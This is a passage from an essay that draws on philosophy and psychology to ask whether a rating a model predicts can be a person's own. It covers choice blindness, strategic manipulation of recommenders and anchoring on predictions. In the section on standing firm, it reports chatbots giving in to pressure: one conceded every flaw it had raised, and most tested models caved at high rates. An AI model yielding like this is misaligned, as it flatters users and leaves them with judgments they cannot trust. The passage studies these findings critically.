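### Consulting the model and then agreeing

Suppose the model predicts 4.5, and Ana then plays the song and gives it 4.5. If she listened properly and would have given it 2 had it bored her, she has made up her own mind, and the prediction was no different from a friend's recommendation. But if she barely paid attention and thought, "Yes, that sounds like me," she has only answered the theoretical question again and agreed with the model about herself.

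When a listener endorses a prediction that she will like a song, a friend might find out whether she is judging the song or going by her past likes by asking her why. She is talking about the song if she mentions how the drums drop out in the second verse, but about her past likes if she says that she always falls for this sort of thing. Some cases are mixed, since seeing a prediction can shift the rating a person gives. Asking why also assumes that the reasons people give for a verdict show how they reached it, and experiments have cast a lot of doubt on that.

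### A liking that somebody implanted

If a technician implanted a love of jazz in Ana while she slept, she might wake up, think about her new enthusiasm and be delighted with it, without feeling any conflict. By Frankfurt's standard, the liking would then be hers. He was willing to accept this consequence, but many philosophers are not.

The philosopher John Christman responded to cases like this by adding conditions about the past. Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the version from 1991. Applied to a liking of Ana's, it has three parts:

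- She did not resist the liking as it developed, if she was paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had been.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she did not resist.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The implanted love of jazz fails, because Ana would have stopped the technician if she had woken up. A love of jazz that grew as she listened to records would normally pass. If the technician had also implanted approval of secret brain operations, the second condition should still exclude her implanted love of jazz.

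But these conditions seem too strict for many ordinary tastes. Suppose Ana's father made her go to Bach concerts when she was eight, and she resisted as hard as she could. At forty she loves Bach. It would be odd to say that this love is not her own because she once resisted the concerts.

Christman's later work gives a better answer. According to *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he came to hold that people are autonomous if sustained self-reflection does not leave them alienated from the way they live, even if they could not give up their deepest commitments. Ana can look back on the concerts at forty without feeling alienated from her love of Bach, so that love meets the condition. In *Autonomous by Default*, Quante (2013) criticises Christman for requiring only non-alienation instead of identification. For taste, though, the weaker requirement seems about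 right. Few people have ever reflected on their liking for marmalade and approved of it, and it is enough that they do not object to it.

Under the weaker requirement, the implanted liking might eventually count as Ana's own too. Suppose she learns what the technician did, is furious, and goes on listening to jazz for ten years. She comes to prefer some players to others, and she would have stopped listening if the music had begun to bore her. The technician wronged her, but the taste now seems to be hers.

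By contrast, she borrowed the 4.5 from her model. She knows where it came from, and after careful thought she may be content to trust the model. Nothing in the rating's history alienates her. Meeting Christman's conditions can show that relying on the model is her own policy, but it doesn't make the 4.5 her judgment of the song, because she hasn't heard the song and judged it by her own powers.

All these accounts also require a lot of self-knowledge. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that his approach appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. If people can't tell which verdicts they reached themselves, their endorsement of a verdict may be poor evidence that it is theirs.

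### Swapped jam and swapped tea

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and the researchers counted at most 26% as detected in any way. In the other cases, people gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

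Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, took the experiment to a supermarket in Lund, where they set up a tasting stand and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of the 180 shoppers, aged 16 to 80, compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the researchers secretly swapped the samples in one of the two comparisons. Each jar was two containers glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at either end and a different jam or tea in each half. When the jams were swapped, the shopper tasted the first one and rated it from one to ten, and while one experimenter asked about the rating, the other closed the jar and turned it over. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then chose a favourite, tasted from that jar again and explained what made it better. Because both jars were now upside down, this second taste was of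 the jam they had rejected.

Shoppers objected immediately in 14.4% of the swapped jam trials and 13.8% of the swapped tea trials. In another 6.2% and 6.9%, they said at the end of the session that they had noticed something. In a further 12.4% and 11.5%, they remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, without realising that it was a different product. Even if all of these count as detections, shoppers missed about two thirds of the swaps. They did better with the least similar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, but still caught fewer than half.

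The shoppers didn't think the two samples tasted much the same, though that would be the obvious explanation for the missed swaps. On average they rated the ease of telling the samples apart at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. People who had missed a swap were about as confident in their choice as people whose samples hadn't been swapped. Half of the shoppers knew they would take home the product they chose, but this didn't help them detect swaps. It made no difference for jam, and for tea they detected fewer swaps than the others, 19.6% against 46.3%.

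Shoppers may have been more likely to notice the swap when they had a stronger preference. For jam, those who caught it had rated the two samples further apart than those who missed it, though this was not true for tea. Many of the shoppers may therefore have had no firm preference. Ana has played her favourite ballad for years, and her liking for it is very different from a first impression of ginger jam.

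### Did they really fail to notice?

A shopper who tastes the wrong jam may notice but say nothing out of politeness. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this on a computer with 41 people, using colour photographs and eight swaps per person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 83% of those they had not reported. Participants' pupils had also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they spoke up, which is a common sign of surprise. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never objected, eight admitted they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

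This is a serious challenge to the jam study, but it doesn't refute it. People may have worked out which pairs had been swapped only afterwards, by remembering which picture they preferred and which one they were asked to explain. They also had to guess which photograph had done better in a competition, so the task tested their memory of a guess about other people's taste. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white pictures of faces by attractiveness, and they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use conjuring tricks.

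Trust in the experimenter affects what people report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer crash during a face-choosing task. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he was out of his depth. Of the people who had watched the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had watched the competent one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A lack of suspicion also doesn't fully explain why people accept swaps. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still accepted some swaps after being told to look for them.

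Reflection may help people detect swaps more than suspicion. Marchant and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% after an interview that helped them recall how they had made their choice. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks endorsement requires real reflection, because the shoppers in Lund had only a few moments to come up with a reason.

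### Swapping the judgments that train AI

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better, so choice blindness could affect what the chatbots learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. Some justified the answer they were shown, and one praised the accuracy of a reply that had called Lucifer a planet. Others gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it.

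Wu then tried the same thing on fifteen language models, none of them among today's leading ones, by calmly telling each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models' earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, apparently because it could no longer reread its reasons.

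### How much does a good defence prove?

A friend who hears Ana defend a 4.5 may take the defence as a sign that the verdict is hers. How good a sign it is depends on how often people defend verdicts that aren't theirs. Suppose the friend starts out thinking it equally likely that the rating came from Ana or that someone swapped it, and suppose that people always defend their real verdicts. In the jam trials, people went along with about 86% of the swaps at the time. At that rate, hearing the defence raises the odds that the rating is Ana's from 1:1 to 1:0.86, a probability of 54%. The probability would be 52% with the 91% found for chatbot answers, and about 70% with the colour photographs, where people let about 44% of the swaps pass.

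In ordinary life nobody secretly swaps people's verdicts, so people who defend a verdict are nearly always defending their own. But if a service filled in Ana's missing ratings with predictions and later showed her the whole list as "your ratings", the list would commonly include verdicts she never gave. Her ability to explain a rating would then be little evidence that she had given it.

The experiments weaken the friend's method of asking Ana for reasons, because someone can talk fluently about a song's drums while defending a number that came from elsewhere. They do less damage to the idea that endorsement makes a verdict one's own, since that idea doesn't depend on who produced the verdict. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2015), in *How choice blindness vindicates wholeheartedness*, even argues that people's readiness to take ownership of choices they never made supports Frankfurt.

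### Can defending a verdict make it one's own?

A shopper who explains why grapefruit is better may be wrong about what they chose a minute ago. They may also have changed their mind without realising it, and be correctly describing what they like now. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) develop this second possibility in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*. They argue that when people attribute an attitude to themselves, they partly describe their minds and partly shape them. How good the description is depends partly on whether people then live up to it. Strijbos and de Bruin draw on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who compares people's authority about their own attitudes to a maker's knowledge of what they have made.

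For the same reason, Strijbos and de Bruin think Moran relies too heavily on making up one's mind. In their example, a parent sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. The parent's spouse stops listening after hearing the same conclusion several times. Similarly, if Ana gives a song 4.5 and defends it warmly but never plays it, her friends will reasonably doubt that she loves it.

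Some evidence suggests that defended choices last. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether swapped choices between faces would carry over to later choices, and Wu reports that they did. If shoppers who went along with the swap bought grapefruit jam for the next ten years, it would be pedantic to tell them they really prefer cinnamon-apple.

But defending a verdict isn't enough to make it one's own. If it were, anyone who could trick Ana into defending a rating could give her a taste, and the experimenters would be doing to shoppers with a jar what the technician did to her with a brain implant. The ten years of grapefruit jam are convincing because the shopper keeps tasting it and could stop liking it at any breakfast. A borrowed 4.5 can become Ana's in the same way if she keeps playing the song and finds that she still means the rating.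 Defending it to friends without ever hearing the song only commits her to a claim she hasn't checked.

### Standing firm

If reasons are poor evidence of ownership, steadiness might be better. *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, proposes measuring good taste by how well a judgment withstands conflict. Its author sent the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in it. When the author pushed back, the model conceded all five. The essay attributes this to business, because companies profit from assistants that please everybody, while a person of taste finds most things intolerable.

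Wu found something similar in another condition, where the experimenter correctly stated which answer a model had chosen, then said, without giving reasons, that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models tested this way, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of them had firmly corrected an experimenter who misreported their choice, so they hadn't forgotten what they preferred.

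Still, only certain chatbots habitually give in. The predictor that Abe and colleagues built for photographs can't give in, because nobody can argue with it, so by the steadiness test it would have firmer taste than Virginia Woolf. A developer could also train a chatbot to refuse every concession. One reader objected on these grounds that the essay amounts to a recipe for giving AI taste, and the essay itself allows that a machine could acquire taste if commercial pressure disappeared.

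Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when that answer was visible and identified as its own. When they told the model that the answer came from another model, the effect disappeared, and it switched answers about a third of the time whether or not it could see the earlier one. So a model can favor an answer because it is labeled as its own, which looks a little like ownership from the outside.

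People often yield too. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some participants called a line shorter when it plainly wasn't, because everyone before them had done so. Kant's young poet was ready to agree with his critics in public. Ana marks down sentimental songs because her friends laugh at them. It would be harsh to conclude that none of these people has a taste or a mind of their own. Sometimes yielding is also right. If the five flaws Claude found were imaginary, it should have withdrawn them, and its mistake was to raise them.

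What makes someone yield is more revealing. Ana has very little reason to lower her 4.5 if a friend says only "you're wrong, that song is awful", but she has a good one if the friend plays her the older song it took its melody from. A person with a taste of their own should be moved more by the second challenge, and Wu put only the first kind of pressure on the models. A model could also learn this pattern from a record of Ana's arguments with her friends, and predict that the older song will bring her rating down to 3. Ana would still have to hear the older song and decide how much the borrowed melody matters to her.

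## Do people judge differently when they know they are being modelled?

Ana knows that her streaming service uses her responses to songs to choose what she will hear next. She may skip a sea shanty she enjoys because she doesn't want the service to play her many more. This is strategic adaptation, which means changing what one chooses or says one likes in order to affect a model or the people who use it. If seeing a prediction on the screen sways her choice, that isn't strategic adaptation, because she isn't trying to affect the model or its users.

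Developers commonly ignore this possibility. They assume that a person's reaction depends on what an algorithm recommends, not on which algorithm recommended it (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*). A model built on that assumption would count Ana's skip as evidence that she dislikes shanties. If she always skipped them, it would learn to imitate how she handles the service, not her taste.

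### Naive and strategic listeners

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, adapted the earlier theory into a model they could test. Suppose a service plays *T* songs, one after another. Write *Z* for a song, *B* for Ana's response to it, such as playing it to the end, skipping it or pressing "like", and *U*(*Z*, *B*) for how much she gets out of responding in that way. She can follow either of two policies:

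- Naive policy: for each song, choose the response *B* with the highest *U*(*Z*, *B*).
- Strategic policy: choose responses so that the expected total of *U*(*Z*, *B*) over all *T* songs is as high as possible, given what she believes about how each response affects the later songs.

When *T* is 1, the policies are the same, because there is no later song to influence.

Suppose that playing the shanty is worth 1 to Ana and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she plays it, the next hundred songs will all be shanties, most of them worse than this one and worth 0.4 each on average. If she skips it, she expects her usual mixture, worth 0.6 each. Then:

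- playing the shanty gives 1 + 100 × 0.4 = 41
- skipping the shanty gives 0 + 100 × 0.6 = 60

A strategic Ana skips the shanty that a naive Ana would play, though both like it equally. She loses 1 by skipping it now but gains 0.2 on each later song, so skipping leaves her better off once more than five later songs depend on her choice.

Only Ana's beliefs about the algorithm affect how she adjusts her listening, and they may be false. If the service doesn't count single plays, she has missed a song she likes without changing what it learns about her. If she believes that it counts likes but not listening time, she can play the shanty to the end and not press the button, without losing any enjoyment. Ratings are equally easy to adjust, since she can love a song and still give it 2. A model that learns from ratings may therefore be easier to mislead than one that learns from what she plays,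 because she has to sit through the music to mislead the second one.

The model gives every song a fixed value, so it can't describe someone who would love the first ten shanties and be sick of them by the thirtieth. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that describing such a person would require a value that depends on the whole sequence of songs. Many people who dread a hundred similar songs probably dread getting sick of them.

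### An experiment with a music player

Nobody can directly observe what Ana likes and compare it with what she plays. But researchers can change what people believe about the algorithm, or how many recommendations are still to come, and see whether their behaviour changes. A naive person behaves the same way in every case.

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it. They excluded 28 people with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, which left 657. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.

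Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. In the first, the researchers asked them to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, they gave each person one of three descriptions of the algorithm, chosen at random. They told one group that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened. The third group's description added nothing. The player actually chose every song at random throughout, so differences between the groups came from what people believed and not from the music.

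In the second session, people who had been told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. These averages give a ratio of 1.8, although the paper's summary gives 1.9. People told about likes gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than people who had received no description, while those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer.

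The drop in the second group is particularly interesting because their instructions did not mention likes. These listeners seem to have already believed that music services use likes, and to have stopped bothering with them once they heard that this one used something else. Strategic listeners in this group should also have stayed longer with songs they wanted more of and left the others sooner. Their listening times varied somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

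The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, click the player's other controls 6.9 more times and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these people gave up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who used music services more than once a week, at 4.7 extra compared with 1.5 for the rest, which makes sense if they cared more about getting good recommendations.

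### Were the participants just being obliging?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If a researcher says that likes matter, participants may press "like" more often to be helpful.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that a wish to please the researchers doesn't explain their results. First, each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, and neither account suggested how to behave, yet the promise of recommendations changed everything the researchers measured. Second, people changed behaviour that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Those who had heard about listening time, for example, gave fewer likes. Third, younger and older people responded differently to the promise, which a shared wish to please would not obviously produce. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips,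 while older ones made 1.3 more and relied on likes and the other controls instead.

These are good arguments against the idea that people were following a hint, but one result fits the strategic model poorly. People who expect no recommendations have little reason to care what the algorithm tracks, so the descriptions should have had a much larger effect on people who expected recommendations. The researchers found no significant difference. Habit may explain this, since people who steer Spotify every day may treat any music player the same way. But people may also cooperate with any system that learns from them, even if they get nothing out of it.

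The counts also can't show that anybody misrepresented their taste. A person who presses "like" on twelve songs they enjoy, rather than on only six of them, is expressing the same taste more fully, and a model could learn more from the extra likes. To detect false likes, the researchers would have had to know what people thought of each song.

The evidence of false likes comes from what participants wrote afterwards. Two said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they didn't care for because they wanted more rock or punk. Another didn't give a thumbs-up to a song they enjoyed if they enjoyed nothing else by the artist. One person deliberately liked and disliked the wrong things on YouTube, and left videos playing in an empty room, to stop the algorithm from learning their preferences. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. One explained that "what I like today might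 not be what I will like tomorrow".

Cen and colleagues report that 47% of participants clearly described behaving strategically on real services, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% figure is uncertain because it is an average from ten separate sessions in which ChatGPT classified the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, such as avoiding an advertisement for fear of seeing more like it, which may have encouraged people to say they did the same. Such behaviour seems to be common, but the study does not establish that half of all listeners do it.

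Even a modest amount of strategic behaviour could mislead a service. Cen and colleagues imagine one that tries out a new algorithm and sees people clicking more. People may be clicking to get different recommendations because they dislike the new ones, but the service could easily conclude that they prefer them.

### Training an AI to be fair

Other experiments, on fairness rather than taste, show people changing their choices for an AI they will never meet again. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

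The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants gave up money to teach it to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) report two experiments on this question in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 offers from a $10 pot, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. People who believed they were training an AI rejected more of these offers than people who had heard nothing about training. They may have done so to earn more later, because they expected to play against the same AI in another session for a larger bonus. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers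 about as often as people who expected to face it themselves.

Acting fairly cost participants little money in these two experiments. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups, unlike the other participants, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that their choices would train an AI. Some of them may have behaved differently because they felt watched rather than because they wanted to teach the AI.

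A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), casts doubt on the idea that people were calculating. In some versions of its task, participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. A calculating participant should accept unfair offers in this case, both to earn money at once and to teach the AI to accept the unfair offers they would make to it later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were acting on intuitions about fairness.

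The psychologist Wouter Kool, who worked on all these studies, had already suggested something similar in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. He says that participants may not really have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, their behaviour doesn't fit the strategic policy. Some of it may not count as strategic adaptation at all, since people may have acted on their sense of fairness without trying to affect the AI.

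In the 2024 studies, Treiman and colleagues also invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to reject more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that these participants had formed a habit, but it is harder to say whether such a habit would amount to a real change in someone's preferences.

Knowing that their data will train an AI may not be enough to change how people behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, asked people to agree to AI training and offered some of them information about how their data would be used. Most agreed, but most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Reading was optional, so those who did it may have cared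 more about fairness from the start. Longer explanations had about the same effect as short ones.

This result suggests that a notice in a streaming service's terms and conditions would hardly affect Ana's ratings, because she would probably never read it. But she may adjust her ratings even without a notice, since the participants in Cen and colleagues' study already had beliefs about how music services learn and acted on them.

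It is uncertain how much of this applies to taste, because most people think an AI ought to make fair offers but hardly anyone thinks it ought to like ballads. The closest parallel in taste is probably embarrassment. Ana already rates sentimental songs lower because her friends laugh at them, and she might rate them lower still if she pictured a model keeping a permanent record of her ratings.

### Why people exaggerate what sets them apart

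Strategic adaptation can also make a whole group's taste look narrower than it is. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata's *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) explains how this could happen even if a service only wants to please its users. It describes a new user's first days on a service as a signalling game, in which the user knows their own taste and acts partly to inform the service, which doesn't. The service first commits to a rule for turning plays into recommendations, then offers the user a bit of everything, and finally settles on one kind of content.

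Suppose most of a service's listeners love dance music and also like ballads. Ben belongs to a smaller group that loves Georgian choral singing and also likes ballads. Neither group likes the other's favourite music. The other choral fans already avoid playing ballads, so the service treats playing a ballad as a sign of a dance fan. It sends choral singing to anyone who has played some or has played nothing, and dance music to everyone else.

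In a slightly simplified version of Haupt and colleagues' example, each song that Ben plays and likes is worth 1 to him. The later recommendations are worth 2 if they suit him and 0 if they don't. The trial period is so short that he comes across only a third of a song of each kind on average. If the number of songs of each kind follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that he comes across at least one ballad is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 0.28, and the chance is the same for choral singing.

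- If Ben plays everything he likes, he can expect 0.67 from the trial period. The service will mistake him for a dance fan if he comes across a ballad but no choral singing, which has a probability of 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. The later recommendations are therefore worth 2 × 0.80, or about 1.59, and his total is 2.26.
- If Ben skips the ballads, he can expect only 0.33 from the trial period, but the service will never mistake him for a dance fan. The later recommendations are worth the full 2, and his total is 2.33.

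So Ben skips ballads that he likes. If the service assumes his choices show what he likes, it will conclude that choral fans don't like ballads. That belief gave him a reason to skip them in the first place, so the pattern continues. The dance fans can play whatever they like, because playing ballads correctly marks them as dance fans.

Ben would do better if all the choral fans played the ballads they like. The service's data would show that everyone enjoys ballads, so it could play them whenever a listener's taste was unclear. Ben would get 0.67 from the trial period and 2 afterwards, a total of 2.67. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, with two groups, each member does at least as well when the whole group behaves honestly. But no choral fan can bring this about alone.

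They also argue that people in Ben's position will play choral pieces they don't like, and so behave more stereotypically than their tastes warrant. Their example doesn't quite support this, because under its recommendation rule the service already recognises anyone who avoids the other two kinds of music, so Ben would gain nothing by playing choral pieces he dislikes. Playing them could help him if the service had to see at least one choral play before it recognised him.

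In Haupt and colleagues' survey, nearly 60% of respondents said they actively tried to shape what TikTok showed them. One watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested, and skipped those from the "wrong" ones. Others hid an interest, such as the respondent who liked hiking but never followed any hikers there. A model trained on these people's TikTok histories would underestimate the range of things they like. Strategic behaviour can also make someone's taste look wider than it is, as it would for the YouTube user who clicked "like" at random to stay unpredictable.

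The theory assumes that users know exactly how the service makes its recommendations, but the survey respondents were mostly guessing. Ben might skip ballads for years to protect his recommendations, even if playing them would not have made those recommendations worse.

One solution Haupt and colleagues propose is for services to promise not to learn from plays of music that everybody likes. Ben could then enjoy his ballads without worrying. Many of Cen and colleagues' participants already did something similar for themselves by using private browsing.

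### When people do the copying

Some users think about other people's recommendations as well as their own. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow certain people and share their videos to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. In a survey of 100 users, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. Two of the 20 who had avoided something for this reason did it so that others wouldn't find out what the service recommended to them.

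People hid and exaggerated their tastes for an audience long before algorithms learned from them. Berger and Heath (2008), in *Who Drives Divergence?*, argue that tastes signal identity. A heavy metal T-shirt helps metal fans find each other, but it stops serving that purpose if fashionable people start wearing it because it looks good with a black jacket. The original fans may then stop wearing the shirt to avoid being taken for something they aren't.

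Berger and Heath tested this at Stanford University with the yellow Livestrong wristbands that people wore to support cancer research. Their assistants sold 38 wristbands in one dormitory and 38 in another on the far side of the campus. A week later, they sold 36 more in a dormitory next door to the first, whose residents took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as geeks. Other assistants gave the students in the first two dormitories a survey, presented as unrelated, that asked which items they had worn in the past two days. They did this once before and once after the geeks got their wristbands.

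The number of students wearing the wristband fell by 32% in the dormitory next to the geeks but by only 6% in the distant one, so boredom alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Dislike doesn't seem to explain it either, because the students had rated their geeky neighbours as different from themselves but not as unlikeable. But the comparison included only 36 people and was at the usual threshold of statistical significance, so a few students behaving differently could have changed the result. Berger and Heath also acknowledge that the wristband may have lost its appeal simply because more people had one.

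The number of wristbands shows what students wore, which is not quite the same as what they liked. Another of Berger and Heath's experiments separates the two better. In it, 76 undergraduates read newspaper articles, and some of them read that graduate students ate the most junk food on campus. In what seemed to be a different study, the undergraduates then chose snacks and drinks, such as an apple or a brownie, and took one of their choices home. Those who had read about the graduate students chose less junk food than usual if other participants were watching, but the article made no detectable difference when they chose alone. This suggests that they liked junk food as much as before but didn't want others to see them choose it.

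Being copied by other people can therefore change the taste someone shows without changing what they like in private. Whether being copied by a machine would have the same effect probably depends on who knows about it. If Ana's model only predicts her ratings for her own use, nobody will confuse her with anyone else, and she has no reason to change under Berger and Heath's theory. But if the service used her model to make playlists for a crowd she would hate to belong to, she might stop playing those songs at parties and keep playing them at home.

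## What happens when people see a model's predictions of their taste?

Ana's streaming service now shows the rating her personal model predicts she will give each new song. She only wants to know whether the song is worth playing, and isn't trying to steer the model as she was when she skipped the sea shanty. But seeing the prediction may change the rating she gives afterwards. If it does, and the model then learns from that rating, the prediction has altered the record of her taste and may have altered her taste as well.

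### Ratings that follow a false prediction

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this question. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read a prediction of 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high number, 2.78 among those who saw the low number, and 3.22 among those who saw no number. The gap of 0.70 between the high and low groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect.

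The second experiment used real predictions. A recommender system learned from each person's ratings of other programmes and chose an unfamiliar one for them to watch. The researchers then showed people the system's real prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. People who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 points above the system's real prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing the real prediction made no difference to the average.

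In the third study, 61 people rated 50 jokes, then rated 40 more while seeing predictions of their ratings. The researchers had shifted 30 of those predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Ratings moved with the predictions, by about 0.35 points for each point of shift.

| What people rated | Gap between high and low predictions | Gap between the resulting ratings | Second gap as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
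| One sitcom episode | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| A programme chosen for each person | 3.0 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 3.0 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Psychologists call it anchoring when a number people have already seen pulls their judgment toward it. Even a number from a wheel of fortune can shift people's estimates of a fact, but the sitcom's viewers seem to have cared where the number came from. When the researchers described the system as still in early development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. With only about 30 people in each group, some of that shrinkage could be chance.

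The anchoring probably happened while people were choosing a rating, rather than while they were watching. Some of the sitcom's viewers saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, and it moved their ratings about as much (3.43 against 2.88). They may still have remembered the episode as slightly better or worse from then on, but nobody asked them to rate it again a few weeks later without the prediction in view.

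Later work by the same group shows that the bias depends on how predictions are presented. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* reports three experiments in which ranked lists produced no discernible bias. A crowd's average rating does act as an anchor, but *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* reports that the personal prediction dominates when people see both. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) found that graphical displays reduce the bias but don't remove it. Ana's service could therefore avoid most of the problem by listing songs in order and leaving out the 4.5.

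### Newcomb's problem with an AI

Knowing that a prediction exists can affect a person's choice even if the person never sees it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this in 1,305 people, most of whom faced a version of Newcomb's problem.

There are two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has already predicted which they will do. If it predicted that they would take only Box B, there is $3 in it, and if it predicted that they would take both, Box B is empty. The participant doesn't know what the AI predicted, and nothing they do now can change what is in the box. Two arguments lead to opposite choices:

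- Causal argument: the $3 is either there or not. Taking both boxes yields $1 more in either case, so take both.
- Evidential argument: if the AI predicts well, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually find it empty. So take only Box B.

If the AI is right with probability *p*, then by the evidential argument Box B alone is worth 3*p* and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone is worth more only if *p* is above two thirds. The causal argument supports taking both boxes whatever *p* is.

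In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had filled it, compared with 26% when a random wheel had. In a larger second study, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15% with a random device. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device. Participants earned 10.7% less than if everyone had taken both boxes, assuming Box B was always full, and 42.9% less assuming it was always empty.

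Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. The comparison with the random device is strong evidence that the AI changed people's choices, but 40% is probably too high an estimate of how many believed in it. Some people gave up the dollar even when there was no predictor. In the second study, participants guessed on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two thirds that the evidential argument requires, and those who took only Box B were not significantly more confident in the AI than those who took both. A few explained that they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. This is a mistake on either argument, because Box B was empty if the AI had expected them to take both boxes. People more willing to take risks also took only Box B more often, so some may simply have been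 gambling.

In another study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted "both boxes" for one group and "only Box B" for the other. In the first group, the share of people who took only Box B fell over the rounds, reaching 30.6% in the last. In the second group, behaviour hardly changed. Across the two groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards its predictions.

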